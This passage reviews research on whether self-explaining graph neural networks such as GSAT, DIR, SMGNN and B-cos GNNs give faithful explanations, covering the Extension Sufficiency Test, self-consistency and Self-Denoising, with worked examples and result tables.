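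The theorem assumes that the label is a fixed function of the graph. It also assumes that the extractor is "hard", meaning that it gives each node either a score of 1 or the lowest score the design uses, which is 0 for SMGNN and $r$ for GSAT. Real extractors produce intermediate scores, though many designs push them towards the extremes. Finally, the theorem assumes that the explanation contains at least one node. For GSAT, this excludes a network that gives every node a score of $r$ and so passes the whole graph to the classifier at reduced strength. Such a network could have an even lower loss in the noise-free form of GSAT that the proof uses.

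The requirement that the same nodes appear in every graph is less important, because an extended version of the theorem allows the anchors to be small subgraphs that vary from graph to graph. Each graph must contain at least one subgraph assigned to its label, and no subgraph can be assigned to two labels. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, selecting them incurs no greater penalty than selecting the correct one.

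The theorem proves that such solutions exist, not that training will find them. A developer can also produce such explanations on purpose.

### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN in the normal way on four kinds of data: the coloured graphs, handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches, molecules labelled by mutagenicity, and sentences labelled by sentiment. They added one isolated comma and one isolated full stop to every sentence so that the punctuation could not reveal the label.

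The last column of the table gives the share of explanations that failed the Extension Sufficiency Test, a new check on whether parts of the graph outside the explanation can change the prediction. The descriptions come from examples or individual training runs.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | What the explanations contained | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GSAT | 100.0% | One red or one blue node | 59.3% |
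| Colours | DIR | 98.0% | Violet for "negative", one blue node for "positive" | 70.2% |
| Colours | SMGNN | 98.9% | Green and violet for "negative", nothing for "positive" | 86.8% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit and some background | 2.4% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | Scattered atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen | 64.5% |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | Scattered atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen | 75.2% |
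| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | Every word | 0.0% |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation for "negative", often filler words for "positive" | 49.5% |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% |

The explanations were sound in two of the ten cases, GSAT on digits and SMGNN on sentences. GSAT's explanations of sentences passed the test only because they left nothing out. SMGNN's explanations of digits pointed to background patches. This is the clearest failure on real data, because a network cannot recognise 87% of digits from the background.

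Some failures also occurred in cases the theorem does not cover. DIR selected violet nodes and punctuation, although its training objective is not one of the theorem's five. SMGNN signalled "positive" by selecting nothing, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. GSAT selected one blue node, which looks reasonable but does not show that the network has to compare the numbers of all the red and blue nodes.

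These results do not show how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers adjusted the settings to encourage short explanations. On the coloured graphs, for example, they cut the share of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1%. But they did not change GSAT's settings, and most of its explanations of molecules still failed. They did not analyse DIR on digits or molecules, where its accuracy was only 20.0% and 53.5%.

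Tests against marked answers give more favourable results. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, GSAT's edge scores had an AUC of 0.99 for the marked groups in mutagenic molecules and 0.91 for benzene rings. Both sets of results can be right, because the AUC tests scored edges instead of nodes, and a high AUC does not mean that the network depended only on those groups.

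### Scores tested on explanations known to be false

Researchers usually validate a faithfulness score by checking whether it rates marked answers higher or damaged ones lower. Azzolin and colleagues instead applied the scores to explanations they knew were false, and counted how many each score rejected. They also tested explanations that contained everything the network needed, such as all the blue nodes in a positive graph. A good score should reject nearly all of the false explanations and almost none of the sufficient ones.

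For scores that measure sufficiency, they altered the graph outside the explanation, up to 50 times where the score involves random changes, and rejected the explanation if any alteration changed the prediction. The table gives the percentage rejected for GSAT:

| Score | False, colours | False, digits | False, molecules | False, sentences | Sufficient, colours | Sufficient, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
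| Plain $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Swapping the rest of the graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 78 | 35 |
| Plain $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 | – | – |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 | 1 | 5 |

On the coloured graphs, robust $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ fails because it deletes only edges, which leaves the numbers of red and blue nodes unchanged. Plain $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ keeps only the explanation and runs the whole network again, including the extractor. If the explanation is a lone green node, there are no red or blue nodes, so the counts are tied at zero, the prediction is still "negative", and the false explanation passes. A lone violet node also gives "negative", so the test can catch that false explanation.

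The swapping test attaches the explanation to the rest of another graph with the same label. On the coloured graphs it rejected 3% of the false explanations and 78% of the sufficient ones, the opposite of what it should do. If the explanation is a violet node, the rest of another positive graph still has more blue nodes than red, so the label doesn't change. But if the explanation is three blue nodes, the rest of the other graph lacks its own blue nodes and may have ten red ones, which would flip the label.

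$\mathrm{Fid}^+$, which measures necessity, has a more basic problem. The green or violet node really is necessary to the classifier, which outputs 0.5 without it. Every test of necessity can fail in this way, because it cannot distinguish a node that the network used as evidence from one that it used as a code.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues designed their test to allow a wider range of changes. It keeps the explanation $R$ and considers every graph $G'$ that lies between $R$ and the full graph:

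$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\left(g(e(G)),\; g(e(G'))\right)$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two predictions are. Taking the maximum means that one revealing change is enough, whereas an average could hide it among many harmless ones. There are too many possible graphs to try them all, so in practice the test works as follows:

1. Keep every node in the explanation and drop each of the others with probability one half.
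2. Keep every edge in the explanation and drop each of the other remaining edges with probability one half.
3. Run the whole network on the result.
4. Repeat, usually 50 times in total, and record the largest change in the prediction.

In the graph with three blue and two red nodes, half of all random draws leave at least as many red nodes as blue ones, so 50 draws will almost certainly expose the violet explanation. With 60 blue nodes and 20 red ones, the chance of exposing it in 50 draws is less than one in a thousand, because dropping about half of each colour nearly always preserves the blue majority. This may be why the test caught only about half of the false explanations on the coloured graphs. More draws raised the share caught for GSAT to about 65%.

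Across all twelve combinations of network and data, the new test rejected between 48% and 100% of the false explanations. It was the only score whose rejection rate was always the highest or within five percentage points of the highest.

The test can also reject faithful explanations, because a graph with half its nodes missing may be out of distribution, which may change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to pass a false explanation. Among explanations known to be sufficient, the test rejected about 1% for the coloured graphs and between 1% and 7% for the digits, depending on the network. They did not measure false alarms on molecules, where half a molecule may be very unlike the training data. Some of the molecule explanations that failed after ordinary training (64.5% and 75.2%) may therefore have been faithful.

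The test cannot detect redundant explanations. Adding irrelevant nodes to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient, and an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes, as GSAT's did on sentences. This matters because redundancy is common. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) traced redundancy to weak pressure for short explanations and identified it as the reason networks trained with different random seeds explain the same graph differently. Combining the explanations of several networks reduces the problem, but training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Stronger pressure for short explanations can also reduce redundancy, but it makes the network more likely to learn a one-node code.

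### When a minimal explanation is enough

An earlier paper, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), proved that, under idealised assumptions, several objectives used to train self-explaining networks are lowest exactly when the network returns a minimal explanation. A minimal explanation is the smallest subgraph that receives the same label as the full graph. One assumption is that the classifier would label any graph correctly, including a fragment. This rules out the violet node as an explanation for "positive", because a violet node alone counts as negative, but it does not rule out the green node as an explanation for "negative".

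Even without any such code, minimal explanations can reveal very little. Suppose one network checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. For a triangle, both output yes, and any single edge is a minimal explanation for both. The paper proves that these two networks have the same minimal explanations for every graph on which they agree. If a graph has three nodes and only the first two share an edge, the second network outputs no. Any one of the three nodes is a valid minimal explanation for this output, though a user would expect it to be the isolated third node.

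A minimal explanation can also have a faithfulness of zero. Suppose a network's prediction depends only on whether the graph has at least one edge, and the explanation highlights a single edge. If the graph has many edges, removing the highlighted one doesn't change the prediction. The explanation is sufficient but not necessary, so its faithfulness is zero when the score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

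Minimal explanations, the smallest subgraphs sufficient for a prediction, work well for tasks that depend on whether a pattern is present. If a network classifies a molecule as positive because it contains an NO₂ group, that group remains sufficient for the label whichever other atoms are restored. Such explanations provably pass the Extension Sufficiency Test, even if the test includes every possible graph. The result applies only to positive labels, since no single part of a molecule proves that the group is absent.

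Comparing red and blue nodes is not a task of this kind, because adding enough red nodes can always reverse a positive label. For tasks like this comparison, Azzolin and colleagues suggest adding a second channel to the network, in which a simple, readable model handles whatever does not depend on the graph's structure. Such a channel could directly represent the rule that the label depends on which colour is more common. In their experiments on three artificial and five real datasets, the combined networks performed at least as well as ordinary self-explaining ones.

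### Explaining the explanation again

If an explanation contains everything that matters, a network that reads only the explanation should select the same parts again. Self-explaining GNNs often fail this check, a problem researchers call self-inconsistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) linked consistency to faithfulness and trained networks to improve it.

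*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, from May 2026, explains this inconsistency. The extractor calculates an edge's score from the states of its two nodes, which depend on messages from the surrounding graph. In the second pass, the first explanation has weakened many edges, which changes the messages and therefore the scores.

In a test on artificial graphs with marked patterns, however, edges inside the pattern mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some other edges varied. The paper's hypothesis is that the network learns stable signals for edges it treats as clearly important or unimportant, and that the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings. In a test of SMGNN on the same kind of graph, very strong pressure to keep explanations short made even the important edges sensitive to their surroundings, as predicted, and accuracy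 fell from at least 95% to 81%.

The paper uses the instability to correct the explanation. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its corrected score is

$$\tilde m = \max\left(0,\; \left(1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|\right)m^{(1)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 both times, while another scores 0.9 and then 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the first keeps its 0.8 and the second drops to 0.45, which reverses their order.

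This method, called Self-Denoising, improved agreement with the marked answers in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets. Many of the gains were small because the original scores were already high. The largest was on benzene rings, where the AUC of an attention-based network rose from 0.835 to 0.874. Self-Denoising had a mixed effect on fidelity. It needs no retraining and added only 4–6% to the computation.

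A consistent explanation can still be false. In the coloured graphs, a network given only its green explanation selects green again because that explanation contains no more blue nodes than red ones. The explanation is perfectly consistent but unrelated to how the network compared the colours.

### An exact sum, but no message paths

B-cos GNNs avoid the extractor altogether. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the usual nonlinear layers with B-cos layers, which respond strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a weight vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ of length 1, the output is

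$$\|\mathbf{x}\|\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c) = \left(|c|^{B-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}\right)\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them and $B$ controls how strict the match must be. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input itself. If nodes add up their messages, the same holds for the whole network. Its output is then exactly the sum of one contribution from each feature of each node, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

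For example, let $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, $\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $B = 2$. The cosine is 0.96, the weights become 0.768 and 0.576, and each input contributes 2.304 to the output of 4.608. Removing the first input would lower the output by 3.168 rather than 2.304, because the cosine would also fall, to 0.6, leaving an output of 1.44. The contributions describe the calculation for a given $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, but they don't predict how the output changes when $\mathbf{x}$ changes.

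Groß and colleagues compared the highest-ranked nodes with marked answers. The scores below measure overlap as in Kosan and colleagues' comparison of repeated runs, so 1 is a perfect match. Each molecule contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms.

| Method | House or ring | Molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
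| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| B-cos GNN | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

These are large improvements, and each explanation took about a millisecond, compared with roughly 300 for GNNExplainer. However, the scores measure plausibility. Groß and colleagues regard faithfulness as settled by the exact sum and leave tests of it to later work. But a correct total does not guarantee correct shares, and the same problem applies to MemExplainer, whose contributions also add up exactly. The comparison with GSAT is also uncertain, because Groß and colleagues could not reproduce its published accuracy on all the datasets.

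Replacing an ordinary GIN with the B-cos version lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.72 on one set of molecules screened against cancer cells and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another screened against HIV. The score was unchanged on three other tasks and rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on digits.

None of these methods shows the paths that messages take. GSAT and similar networks give each node or edge a single score for all layers, and their explanations leave out the extractor's own calculation. In the coloured graphs, the comparison that determines the label happens entirely inside the extractor. Self-Denoising adjusts the same scores, so it cannot add the missing paths.

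B-cos GNNs come closer. The three-node line A–B–C is a very simple B-cos GNN, because a B-cos layer that takes one number and outputs one number can return its input unchanged. For A's score of 10, the method would report contributions of 2 from A, 4 from B and 4 from C. These are correct, but B's 4 combines two routes worth 2 each.

A B-cos GNN is linear once the weights for a particular input are fixed. The sum over message paths that He and colleagues derived for linear GNNs would therefore recover the missing detail by dividing each node's contribution exactly among its paths. Groß and colleagues have not done this, and they leave even contributions for individual edges to future work.
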